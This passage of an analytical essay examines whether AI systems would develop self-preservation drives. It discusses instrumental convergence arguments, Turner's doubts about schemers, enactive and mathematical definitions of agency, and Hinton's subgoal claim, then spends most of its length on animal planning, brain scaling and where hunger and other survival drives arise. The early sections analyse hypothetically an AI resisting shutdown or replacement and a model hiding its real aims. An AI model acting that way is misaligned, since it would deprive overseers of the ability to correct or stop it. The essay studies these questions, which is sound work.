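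Thorstad's other main objection is that the result depends on what counts as one outcome. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all those states alike because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

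He disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent might avoid shutdown in modest ways without seeking that much power, so his paper makes a weaker case against ordinary self-preservation than against catastrophe.

Gallow also assumes random desires but reaches a different conclusion. He sets aside the point that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a random number to every way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent of one another, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In any single decision, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. He concludes that we should not think her more likely than not to make choices that promote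 her own survival.

The chance that staying on is better than shutdown rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the agent can choose what happens afterwards. If the agent in the small case cannot choose which of the three outcomes it gets by staying on, it must compare shutdown with their average. When the rewards are symmetric, shutdown and the average are equally likely to be better. The 3/4 figure applies when the agent can choose among the three. Gallow finds a bias of this sort in decisions with several stages, towards acts that allow more choices later. He says this differs from a bias towards survival, though the two can overlap.

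Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. This may work against survival, since a new and disruptive agent could make the future less predictable by remaining in it. Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires unchanged, but this doesn't require survival either, because an agent that dies has not changed its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this bias, rejecting the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps to achieve them.

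Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that desires are independent, which is hard to accept for a trained system. An agent that likes a world with a hundred paperclips will probably also like a world with a hundred and one. If it values every extra paperclip, then nearly every future in which it keeps making them is better, by its standards, than one in which production stops. The result shows that rationality alone does not imply a desire to survive, but it is much less informative about an agent with an open-ended task.

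*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these views. It argues that instrumental convergence contains a "kernel of truth", but that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they give, so the thesis doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

Turner later became sceptical of arguments that AI systems will be dangerous by default. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he calls it implausible that just scaling up networks, with pretraining and some light training on human ratings, could produce a schemer, meaning a system that hides its real aims. He excludes systems deliberately trained to be autonomous. In the comments, one reader describes a system trained for a very long time by reinforcement to achieve outcomes, and the reply is that if you train for agency, you might well get it. Another commenter doubts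 that "light" still describes how companies train their models. On this view, the kind of training matters more than the size of the network, and companies have been adding the riskier kind.

### Having something to lose

The arguments so far start with an agent that has goals and concern whether survival would serve them. The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science, starts with survival. Its founder, the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela, and the biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word autopoiesis, or self-creation, to describe a system whose processes form a closed network that keeps producing itself and separates itself from its surroundings. The simplest example is a cell, whose metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that holds them together.

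According to Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo identified a tension in this idea in 2005. A cell has to let in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to keep them out to remain distinct from its surroundings. It handles this by regulating what crosses its membrane according to its own state and conditions outside. In Di Paolo's view, this already makes the cell a rudimentary agent, for which things are good or bad depending on whether they help it continue.

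He says an AI that cared about its survival would need a body, though not necessarily a humanlike one. The body's parts would have to depend on each other and on exchanges with the outside, with nothing guaranteed. He imagines a robot that keeps its skills only by using them but overheats when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a robot would care more fundamentally about existing than about finishing the work.

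These conditions don't depend on size. A bacterium meets them without any neurons, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses bacteria and the Venus flytrap to show that agency doesn't imply intelligence. Connecting a language model to a robot would not be enough to meet them. The same paper suggests that engineered systems may need to learn in the physical world to have agency, but that physical interaction alone may not give a system an objective of its own.

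The conditions do not rule out machines in principle. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns three enactive requirements into engineering ones: a body, participation in language with others, and precariousness, meaning that the system's continuation is uncertain and depends on what happens to it. It says that disembodied language agents meet only the second requirement, but that some existing artificial systems meet all three. If that is right, an engineer can build precariousness deliberately, but adding parameters to a chatbot does not create it.

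Many researchers define agency without mentioning self-maintenance. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, measure agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) concludes that language model agents lack intelligence but already have agency, partly because they make choices and their responses affect what they read next. By these definitions, a system could have a great deal of agency even if it had no stake in its own survival.

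### Measuring the stake

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, put a version of the enactive idea into mathematical form. They begin with a viability function V(x, E), which measures how far a system in state x and environment E is from a breakdown such as running out of energy or suffering irreversible damage. A policy π sets how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. Its expected viability over a period of length T is

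J(π) = E_π[ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ],

where E_π means the average when the system follows that policy. They define agency as

𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|,

the sensitivity of expected viability to the system's own policy. If its choices make little difference to its continued existence, its agency is low.

A robot that has to recharge shows how this works. Let V be the number of hours of charge left, with a full battery lasting 10 hours, and suppose that a robot with an empty battery breaks down for good. Over 80 hours, a robot that never recharges accumulates 10²/2 = 50 units of viability. Another robot returns to the charger whenever it has two hours left and, for simplicity, recharges instantly. It goes through ten cycles of eight hours with an average charge of six hours, which gives 10 × 8 × 6 = 480. If a robot adopts the recharging policy with probability p and otherwise never recharges, then

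J(p) = 50 + 430p.

The slope is 430, so its survival depends heavily on what it does.

For an ordinary chatbot, let V be 1 as long as an intact copy of its parameters exists and 0 otherwise. The chatbot's answers do not change its stored parameters, so J has the same value under every policy and the slope is zero. But if a language model agent had permission to delete or copy its own files, some of its actions would affect V. Giving a model new tools could therefore raise its agency, by this definition, without making it larger.

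Solé and colleagues use the idea to explain what they call the agency gap. They place animals and machines in a conceptual space with axes for computational complexity, agency and the complexity of interactions between agents. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Developers can copy, pause, reset or restart them without intrinsic loss, and people choose their objectives. If this picture is fair, scaling increases a system's computational complexity but leaves its agency roughly unchanged. But the gap follows largely from defining agency as self-maintenance, and the same systems might rank much higher in agency on Boddy and Joseph's definition.

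The formula also measures how much a system has at stake, which is different from a tendency to survive. In the robot example the slope is 430 whatever the value of p, so by this measure a robot that always ignores its charger has as much agency as one that never misses it. Solé and colleagues' verbal definition, a system's capacity to regulate its interactions so as to maintain itself, would distinguish the two robots.

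The formula has a related problem if the policy is a setting that the robot can adjust gradually, such as how much charge should remain when it turns back. At the best setting, a small change in either direction makes almost no difference to J, and the slope is zero. Taken literally, the formula would then assign no agency to a robot that had perfected its own survival. Comparing J across a wide range of policies would capture the intended idea better than its slope at one point.

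### A model that loses its place

A harder case is a model that a company withdraws because of its outputs. Quanta Magazine claims that what a language model today says "has no bearing on what it is". Suppose a company withdraws a chatbot after six months because it insults customers, whereas a polite version would have stayed in service for two years. If V is 1 while the model is in service, J is 6 months for the rude policy and 24 for the polite one. The model's outputs now greatly affect how long it stays in service, so the formula attributes agency to it.

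An enactivist could object that the company still has the file intact and could put the model back into service tomorrow. If V measures whether the parameters are intact, as it did for the ordinary chatbot, the slope is zero again. The answer therefore depends on whether "the model" means the stored parameters or the working service, which the formula does not specify. If the company deleted every copy, the slope would be positive under either definition.

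A sheepdog has a stake in its own life even though its fate depends partly on its owner, so the fact that people decide the model's fate does not by itself show that the model lacks such a stake. The more relevant difference is that the dog's body constantly repairs and feeds itself, and the dog changes its behaviour when it is hungry or in danger. The chatbot does nothing to maintain its parameters. Unless somebody tells it about the complaints or retrains it in response to them, it will keep insulting customers until it is withdrawn.

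The case shows that Quanta's claim is too strong, because a model's outputs can affect whether it continues to exist, at least as a service. This doesn't make the model care whether it continues to exist.

### Whether the enactive view answers Hinton

An essay in Quanta Magazine concludes that Hinton's argument fails on the enactive view, since self-preservation would have to be a system's core goal, not a subgoal. That inference is the essay's own, and it goes too far. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, even though, on the enactive view, winning doesn't matter to the program. A language model agent could protect its own operation in the same way, without a body or any stake in existing.

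An enactivist might reply that a system without needs of its own has no real goals, so survival cannot be a subgoal of anything. This may be right about the word "goal", but if a system chooses its actions by predicting which will complete a task, the difficulty of switching it off could be much the same whether or not its goals are real. Mitchell accepts a similar point when she warns that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

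Hinton also makes a stronger claim, that AI systems "want to survive like we do". The enactive view is a serious objection to this claim. People don't eat only to complete their tasks, and they usually still want to live when those tasks are done. Hinton's subgoal argument gives no reason to expect that of a machine, because it supports only derived self-preservation, in which a system protects itself in order to achieve its other goals.

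Derived self-preservation and a survival drive would lead an agent to respond differently to a better replacement. Suppose an agent learns of a successor that shares its goal and is better at achieving it. If the agent's self-preservation is derived, it should hand over the work and accept shutdown, because q₀ in the earlier inequality is now higher than q₁. An agent with a survival drive would still have a reason to resist.

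## How planning varies with brain size in animals

Derived self-preservation depends on the ability to plan. If animals with larger brains plan better, biology gives some support to the planning part of the argument from growth. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons between species, and few of the tests measure planning directly.

### Sutskever's graph

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end because computing power keeps growing but data is limited. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying "we have but one internet." He also showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in animals. Most species lay close to a straight line, but hominids, here meaning humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, lay on a steeper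 one.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a straight line represents a power law:

B = kMᵇ

B is brain mass, M is body mass, k is a constant and b is the slope of the line. If b is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy as another has a brain 5.6 times as heavy. If b is 1.5, its brain is 32 times as heavy. A steeper slope means brains grew more for each increase in body size.

According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, Sutskever called the hominids a precedent, an example in biology of "some kind of different scaling". He suggested that AI developers might also find a new way to scale once the old one runs out. Later in the talk he predicted that superintelligent systems would be "agentic in real ways", whereas current ones were only very slightly agentic, but he did not base this prediction on the graph.

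It is hard to derive a scaling law for behaviour from the graph of hominid brain size against body size, because neither axis measures behaviour. A scaling law for language models relates a network's size to its performance, whereas the slope of this graph would be the same whether hominids used their extra brain tissue for planning, throwing or gossip. The hominids are also close relatives on one branch of the evolutionary tree, so together they count as roughly one independent case.

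In a 2017 talk, Sutskever suggested that human brains grew because early humans came to compete mainly with each other, so selection favoured the slightly more intelligent members of a tribe. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported this. If he was right, the same competition could also have changed how hominids pursued their goals, independently of brain size.

### A scaled-up primate brain

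The human brain is built much like that of other primates, although hominid brains may be unusually large for their bodies. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel established this by counting cells. She and Roberto Lent developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the relation between brain size and neuron number differs between orders of mammals, and that primates pack more neurons into the same volume. In its number of neurons, the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", with about three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

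*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons. Its ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and some other primates have a higher ratio. Humans stand out for their total number of neurons, which our ancestors may have reached by overcoming a limit on the energy available to the brain.

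This is probably the best biological evidence for the scaling view. If people plan further ahead than gorillas do with a brain of the same general design, additional neurons may account for much of the difference. But Herculano-Houzel's rules describe anatomy, and two brains that fit them can still differ in their wiring or in what their owners learn.

The location of neurons also matters. The African elephant has more neurons than humans do, but the extra ones are in its cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that its cerebral cortex has about twice the mass of ours but only about a third as many neurons. A defender of scaling can therefore argue that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons, but must then accept that a higher total across the whole brain is not enough.

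### Self-control in 36 species

The largest behavioural comparison is *The evolution of self-control* (2014), in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an experimenter hides food in the middle of an opaque tube, and the animal learns to take it out through either open end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food and is tempted to grab it directly. It fails if it bumps into the front of the tube before going round to an end. Each animal had ten attempts.

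In the other task, called A-not-B, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A. The experimenter then moves the food to container B while the animal watches. If the animal searches under A anyway, it has failed to suppress a habit. Each animal had one attempt in this task.

Great apes scored highest. Across all species, absolute brain volume best predicted scores, while brain size relative to body mass had no significant effect. Among primates, relative size did predict scores, but less strongly than absolute size. Species with broader diets also scored higher, but social group size did not predict scores. The sample included 23 primate species and only seven bird species, and MacLean and colleagues cautioned that the results might not hold more generally.

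Neither task requires much planning. Self-control in the strict sense means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praised the size of the dataset but denied that it showed how self-control evolved. He and others prefer to say that the tasks measure motor self-regulation, the ability to hold back an unproductive movement. An animal could pass the cylinder task by repeating the route it learned with the opaque tube, without representing the consequences of its actions.

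Self-regulation matters for planning because an animal that always acts on its first impulse can't compare two courses of action. But it is at most a precondition, since a dog that waits at the kerb on command isn't necessarily predicting what the traffic will do.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two tasks measure the same thing. Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed MacLean's data in *Self-control has a social role in primates* and found no significant correlation between cylinder and A-not-B scores in the few primate species they could compare. They regard A-not-B as the better test of self-control and the cylinder task as a test of causal reasoning. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on A-not-B, while the major groups of animals did not differ significantly on the cylinder task.

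Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, take the opposite view of A-not-B. They object that a single attempt is a poor measure of an ability that comes in degrees. MacLean's version also had a third container that never held food, and searching it apparently counted as a failure of inhibition, although no animal had a habit of looking there. In another experiment, New Caledonian crows did better at A-not-B after learning to follow the movements of human hands, which suggests that attention affects the result. Specialists disagree about which test is faulty, so a link between brain volume and test scores is weak evidence about planning.

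### Apes, crows and spiders

Kabadayi and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with three members of the crow family that MacLean had not tested. Five ravens succeeded on all 50 attempts, ten jackdaws on 97 of 100, and ten New Caledonian crows on 92 of 100. The table compares their results with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Average score (%) | Volume inside the skull (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
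| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |

The jackdaws scored higher than the gorillas, although gorilla brains are about 94 times as large. In MacLean's own data, the scrub jays nearly matched the wolves, whose brains are more than 40 times as large, and the capuchins did slightly better than the gorillas.

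Brain volume is a crude measure, however, and birds' brains are unusually dense with neurons. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) discusses a cell count by Olkowicz and colleagues from the same year, which found that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A chimpanzee's brain has about 25 times the volume of a raven's, so if the raven's is twice as dense, the chimpanzee still has roughly 13 times as many neurons.

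The gap is smaller if one counts only neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Some crows and parrots have as many neurons there as some primates, according to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*. Among the ten bird species that Kabadayi and colleagues analysed, those with larger brains did better on the cylinder task. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons were also more innovative. More neurons may therefore help among animals with similar brains, even though neuron number is a poor way to rank a crow against an ape.

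Part of the apparent effect of brain size may come from the test itself. Four of MacLean's bird species, including zebra finches and orange-winged amazons, improved over their ten attempts, perhaps because they were still learning what a transparent surface was. Kabadayi's crows had been familiar with such surfaces since they were young. Great tits, whose brains are much smaller than a jackdaw's, scored 80 per cent in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, matching the rhesus macaques. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* found that cats could match the apes, and that the size of the apparatus affected the cats' performance.

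Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, offer a more direct test of planning. They are about a centimetre long and have tiny brains. In laboratory experiments, Robert Jackson and colleagues put them on a platform from which they could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders usually took the right one, although they had to climb down and lose sight of the prey to reach it. They may follow a fairly simple rule, tracing an unbroken path back from the prey with their eyes and heading for where it begins. But they choose the route before setting out, which meets at least a modest definition of planning.

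### Where planning pays

An animal's surroundings might help explain whether it plans, if brain size alone doesn't. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated predators and prey that hunt and flee by sight in different habitats to see where planning improved the prey's chances. Planning gave a significant advantage on land but not in water, and the advantage was greatest in patchy landscapes like savanna, where open ground alternates with clumps of cover.

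How far an animal can see limits how much time it has to plan. Even clear water blocks much of the light, so most things a fish can see are already within striking distance. Above the surface, an animal can see at least a hundred times as far. Suppose a predator approaches at 5 metres a second. An animal that spots it 200 metres away has 40 seconds to react. A fish that spots it 2 metres away has 0.4 seconds, which is too little time to compare three escape routes, however powerful its brain. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes the very fast escape response that fish have instead, which runs through a dedicated pathway in the brain.

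Time to plan is useful only if an animal has worthwhile alternatives to compare. A patchy landscape provides them, because each movement may hide the prey or expose it. There, an animal that can imagine where predator and prey will be a few steps later has an advantage over one that relies on habit. Planning helps less on a bare plain, where every route leaves the prey in full view, or in dense undergrowth, where the prey cannot see far enough to plan.

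On this account, some animals moved into surroundings where planning was useful, and selection could then favour brains that were better at it. Brain growth alone does not explain why planning appeared. For artificial networks, this suggests considering whether the training tasks reward looking ahead, as well as how large the network is. Training is unlikely to produce planning in a model that only ever needs to react, however many parameters it has.

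The simulations show that planning would have been useful, but not that it evolved for this reason. They also cover only one kind of problem. Some fish, for example, use tools, which can require planning that doesn't depend on seeing a predator from far away.

### Bennett's five innovations

Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who also publishes on brain evolution, offers an alternative to pure scaling in *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*. He divides the history of the human brain into five innovations, each building on the one before.

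| Animals | Main change in the brain | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| First animals with a left and a right side | First brain, with neurons that class things as good or bad | Steering towards food and away from harm |
| First vertebrates | Basal ganglia and an early cortex | Learning by trial and error |
| First mammals | Neocortex | Simulating an action before taking it |
| First primates | New regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex | Modelling one's own mind and the minds of others |
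| First humans | Possibly a direct link from motor cortex to larynx | Language |

Planning began with mammals. Bennett thinks early vertebrates had model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has led to reward. A fish can learn its way through a maze by this method and remember it a year later. But if a familiar path becomes dangerous, the fish has to swim down it and get hurt before its habits change. An animal with model-based learning can use what it already knows to predict the danger and avoid the path.

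His main evidence comes from rats. When a rat hesitates at a fork in a maze, its brain activity represents the possible paths ahead before it chooses one. In an experiment by Steiner and Redish, rats sometimes passed up a fairly good reward in the hope of a better one, then found that the better one involved a long wait. They looked back, neurons in the neocortex represented the option they had given up, and they later chose differently. This is hard to explain if rats learn only from the outcomes of actions they have taken.

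According to Bennett, primates can also plan for needs they don't yet feel. He cites an experiment in which monkeys, unlike rats, could choose an option that would prevent thirst later, even though they weren't yet thirsty.

If Bennett is right, enlarging a brain that learns only by trial and error would make it better at trial-and-error learning, but planning would require a new kind of processing. He also thinks animals had goals long before they could plan by simulating actions, since they were already sorting the world into good and bad around 600 million years ago. This counts against the view that goals and planning both come from having a large brain.

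Bennett sees signs in evolution that, as in AI, more data brings better performance. But he insists that language is not just scaled-up primate communication. Chimpanzees have the brain areas that humans use for language, but human infants share attention with adults and take turns in proto-conversations, which gives them a different way to learn. His view is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's finding, because a scaled-up brain could acquire a new ability from a new way of learning.

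Birds complicate the third step, because crows and parrots have no six-layered neocortex, yet their behaviour suggests planning. Bennett says that he is tracing only the human lineage and that other animals may have evolved the same abilities with different structures. If birds can plan without a neocortex, planning depends on the processing rather than the particular tissue. An artificial network might likewise learn to simulate outcomes during training, without its developers adding a new component. Finding out whether language models do so requires experiments on the models themselves.

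### Correlation and cause

Shared ancestry weakens comparisons across species. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans are four entries in MacLean's dataset but are closer to one independent case. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction doesn't add independent cases. Large brains combined with flexible behaviour evolved separately in apes, in crows and parrots, and arguably in cephalopods such as octopuses and cuttlefish. Dunbar and Shultz note that cuttlefish do well on tests of delayed reward.

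Ecology could also produce the correlation. An animal with a varied diet may need both a large brain and the ability to hold back, so the two would go together even if neither causes the other. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites an analysis that linked brain size to diet, home range and the time of day when animals are active. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found that ecology mattered in that group too. But the connection with diet isn't consistent. Pheasants with broader diets did worse on tests of inhibition.

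Breeding experiments can provide stronger evidence of cause. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, examined female guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15 per cent in relative brain mass, with matching differences in the number of neurons. Earlier tests had found cognitive differences between the lines.

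These guppies are perhaps the closest biological equivalent to scaling a neural network, because breeding changed the number of neurons while leaving the basic design much the same. They are good evidence that extra neurons can improve cognition. However, the earlier tests mostly concerned learning, and a 15 per cent difference is small compared with the tenfold increases developers have made in language models.

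## Where animals' survival drives come from

The guppy experiments suggest that extra neurons can make a fish better at learning, but not that extra neurons are what makes it eat when it is hungry or flee from a predator. Organisms with tiny brains, or no brain at all, also have survival drives, which we would not expect if brain growth had produced those drives.

### Food and danger before large brains

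The bacterium *E. coli* has no neurons, but it swims towards food. It travels in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the nutrient concentration around it is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it. A similar mechanism moves it away from some harmful chemicals. The worm *C. elegans* does more with its 302 neurons. It follows chemical gradients to the bacteria it eats, and it backs away when something touches its head.

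This can loosely be called a drive, even though a bacterium probably feels nothing and has no idea of its own survival. Larger animals don't need that idea either. Their hunger, thirst, fear and pain each deal with particular threats, and together give them a standing tendency to stay alive.

In vertebrates, these drives depend on brain structures older than those that later grew most. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes early ancestors whose nervous system ended at the front in the forerunners of the midbrain and the neighbouring diencephalon. Like the lancelets, the small filter feeders that represent them today, they apparently had no telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. The hypothalamus, which forms the floor of the diencephalon, helps coordinate foraging, eating, defence, aggression, sex and parental care in all vertebrates.

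### Learning and steering

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they learn from scratch. He assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and may only make the body twitch, but experience gradually adjusts it. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which contains inherited instructions for specific situations, such as how to vomit or when to get goosebumps.

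The steering subsystem also directs what the learning subsystem learns. When an animal is undernourished, it produces hunger, begins to reward the cortex for getting food, and lowers fertility and sensitivity to pain. Animals with similar learning machinery can therefore learn different behaviors if their rewards differ. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns. Byrnes compares this with machine learning, where one algorithm can master either chess or Go depending on the reward and the data.

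Byrnes also explains why innate reactions need circuits of their own. Mice avoid looming shapes, which are often attacking birds, without having to learn to. The visual cortex may also come to recognise these shapes, but which of its neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so genes cannot connect those neurons to an escape response in advance. The mouse therefore needs a second visual system, in the midbrain, whose connections its genes can specify despite the genomic bottleneck. If Byrnes is right, extra cortex could not by itself have given mice their fear of birds.

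Byrnes rejects the old, discredited theory that evolution stacked a rational brain on top of an emotional one and a reptilian one, though this account resembles it. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. Fruit flies have a learning structure called the mushroom body, and a study he cites found that even *C. elegans* has one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses.

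The proportion of the brain devoted to learning changed as brains evolved. The telencephalon, most of which belongs to the learning subsystem, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 45 per cent of a crocodile's, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's. Some parrots reach 77 per cent. Byrnes concludes that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem. This supports the argument from growth for planning, but in Byrnes's account drives have a separate origin.

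### Copies and new cell types

Chen and Macosko (2026) use this division to explain a surprising result about neurons, and they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea. Their preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, had not been peer reviewed when they posted it.

The first complete cell atlases of the mouse brain show that the greatest variety of cell types lies deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. To make an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in individual cells, group cells with similar patterns into types, and map where each type occurs in the brain. The atlases contain thousands of types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but their subregions largely repeat the same types with modest local variations. Many neuroscientists had instead expected the cortex to contain an exceptional variety of neurons, and one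 estimate suggested as many as 1,000 types.

Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

T = kNᵃ

Here N is the number of neurons, T is the number of neuron types, k is a constant and a determines how quickly T grows with N. They propose that a is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If the two values were 0.2 and 1.2, for illustration, ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

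Chen and Macosko start from what each subsystem does. The cortex can use much the same circuitry to process faces, music or mathematics, because its content comes mostly from its inputs. Evolution could therefore increase its capacity by adding copies of existing units. The cortex in the human lineage doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, as the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. They compare this with adding parameters to an artificial network without changing its algorithm.

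Copying would not help with swallowing. The brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the head in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. A circuit for swallowing can't detect thirst, so each new function tends to need its own specialised cells. Chen and Macosko regard the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function, the part that determines what counts as success. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had a simple reward function that gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal's reward function has to cover far more, because an animal can fail in many ways and often gets no second attempt.

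The atlases provide good evidence about where neuron types are in a mouse, but they mainly compare regions of one species' brain, so they do not directly show how the number of types changed during evolution. To find out, biologists would need to count types in the same regions across species with brains of different sizes. Chen and Macosko do say that learning structures have kept similar numbers of types during evolution, while the midbrain has continued to gain new ones.

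Their link between cell types and drives is also partly an interpretation. A pattern of gene activity identifies a cell type but not its function, and many brainstem types may control breathing or swallowing without motivating anything. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, also complicates the link, because Chen and Macosko include it among the regions with diverse cell types but do not assign it to either subsystem.

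Even so, their account shows an ambiguity in the claim that brains "grew". A brain can gain more cells of the kinds it already has, or it can gain new kinds of cells, and on this account new drives came with the new kinds. Scaling up a language model is much closer to adding more cells of existing kinds.

### Removing the cortex

Experiments on living animals provide more direct evidence about where drives come from. When researchers removed the cortex from rats and cats, the animals mostly continued to look after themselves, which suggests that the cortex does not produce these drives.

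According to Merker, rats that have recovered from the removal of their cortex groom, climb, swim, play, eat and defend themselves. A casual observer would see nothing badly wrong with them in an ordinary cage. Both sexes can mate, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can later raise pups, though their care is deficient in some ways. Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell (1976), in *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, found that cats that lost their cortex soon after birth also ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately. Two of the cats learned to choose between visual patterns in a maze.

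*Affect before diagnosis* describes a class in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour and identify the one without a cortex. Twelve chose the wrong rat, generally because the one without a cortex seemed more engaged and exploratory. Cats without a cortex fly into a rage at stimuli that would hardly affect an intact cat, which suggests that the cortex normally restrains rage and is not its source.

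*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats without most of their neocortex often feed and fight at the wrong time or in the wrong place. They also stop hoarding food, according to *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, a review by a self-described non-expert. Whishaw (1985) notes that nest building, unlike grooming, seems to depend on the cortex. Hoarding and nest building both prepare for future needs, so the cortex may contribute more to such preparation than to hunger itself.

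These experiments remove only part of the learning subsystem, leaving the striatum and cerebellum. Rats without a cortex still do as well as other rats on several learning tests. The results show that many survival behaviours don't need a cortex, but those behaviours may still need some capacity to learn.

Humans also rely on the cortex more than rats do, and severe damage to it usually leaves a person with little or no intentional behaviour. A drive might persist in such a person without the means to act on it. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* recounts from Merker's work that children born without a cortex can still smile and laugh with pleasure, or cry and arch their backs in aversion.

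### Switching hunger off and on

Other researchers have left the cortex intact and removed a source of hunger by targeting AgRP neurons, a small population in the hypothalamus that becomes more active when an animal goes without food. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes how hormones signal the body's nutritional state to these cells. Stimulating the cells makes a mouse search for food and eat, and inhibiting them stops it from eating.

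Adult mice starve to death within a few days if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. Their cortex and a lifetime's experience of eating are not enough to keep them fed.

AgRP neurons may not be the only source of hunger. They work largely by inhibiting other cells, so destroying them may release signals that actively suppress eating. Also, *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying them in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. The developing brain can presumably compensate, which suggests that several circuits can support the drive.

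In an experiment published in 2011, neuroscientists instead switched the neurons on. They gave AgRP neurons in mice a light-sensitive protein so that light would make them fire. Activating only about 800 of these neurons made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the researchers activated more neurons, or stimulated them more often or for longer. They had received no training and had never experienced the stimulation before, so they did not have to learn the response. It was also specific to food, because the mice ate but did not drink. Stimulating neighbouring POMC neurons reduced how much mice ate and weighed.

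AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite, but the mouse still goes on to eat the meal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the neurons send a signal whose effect continues after their activity drops.

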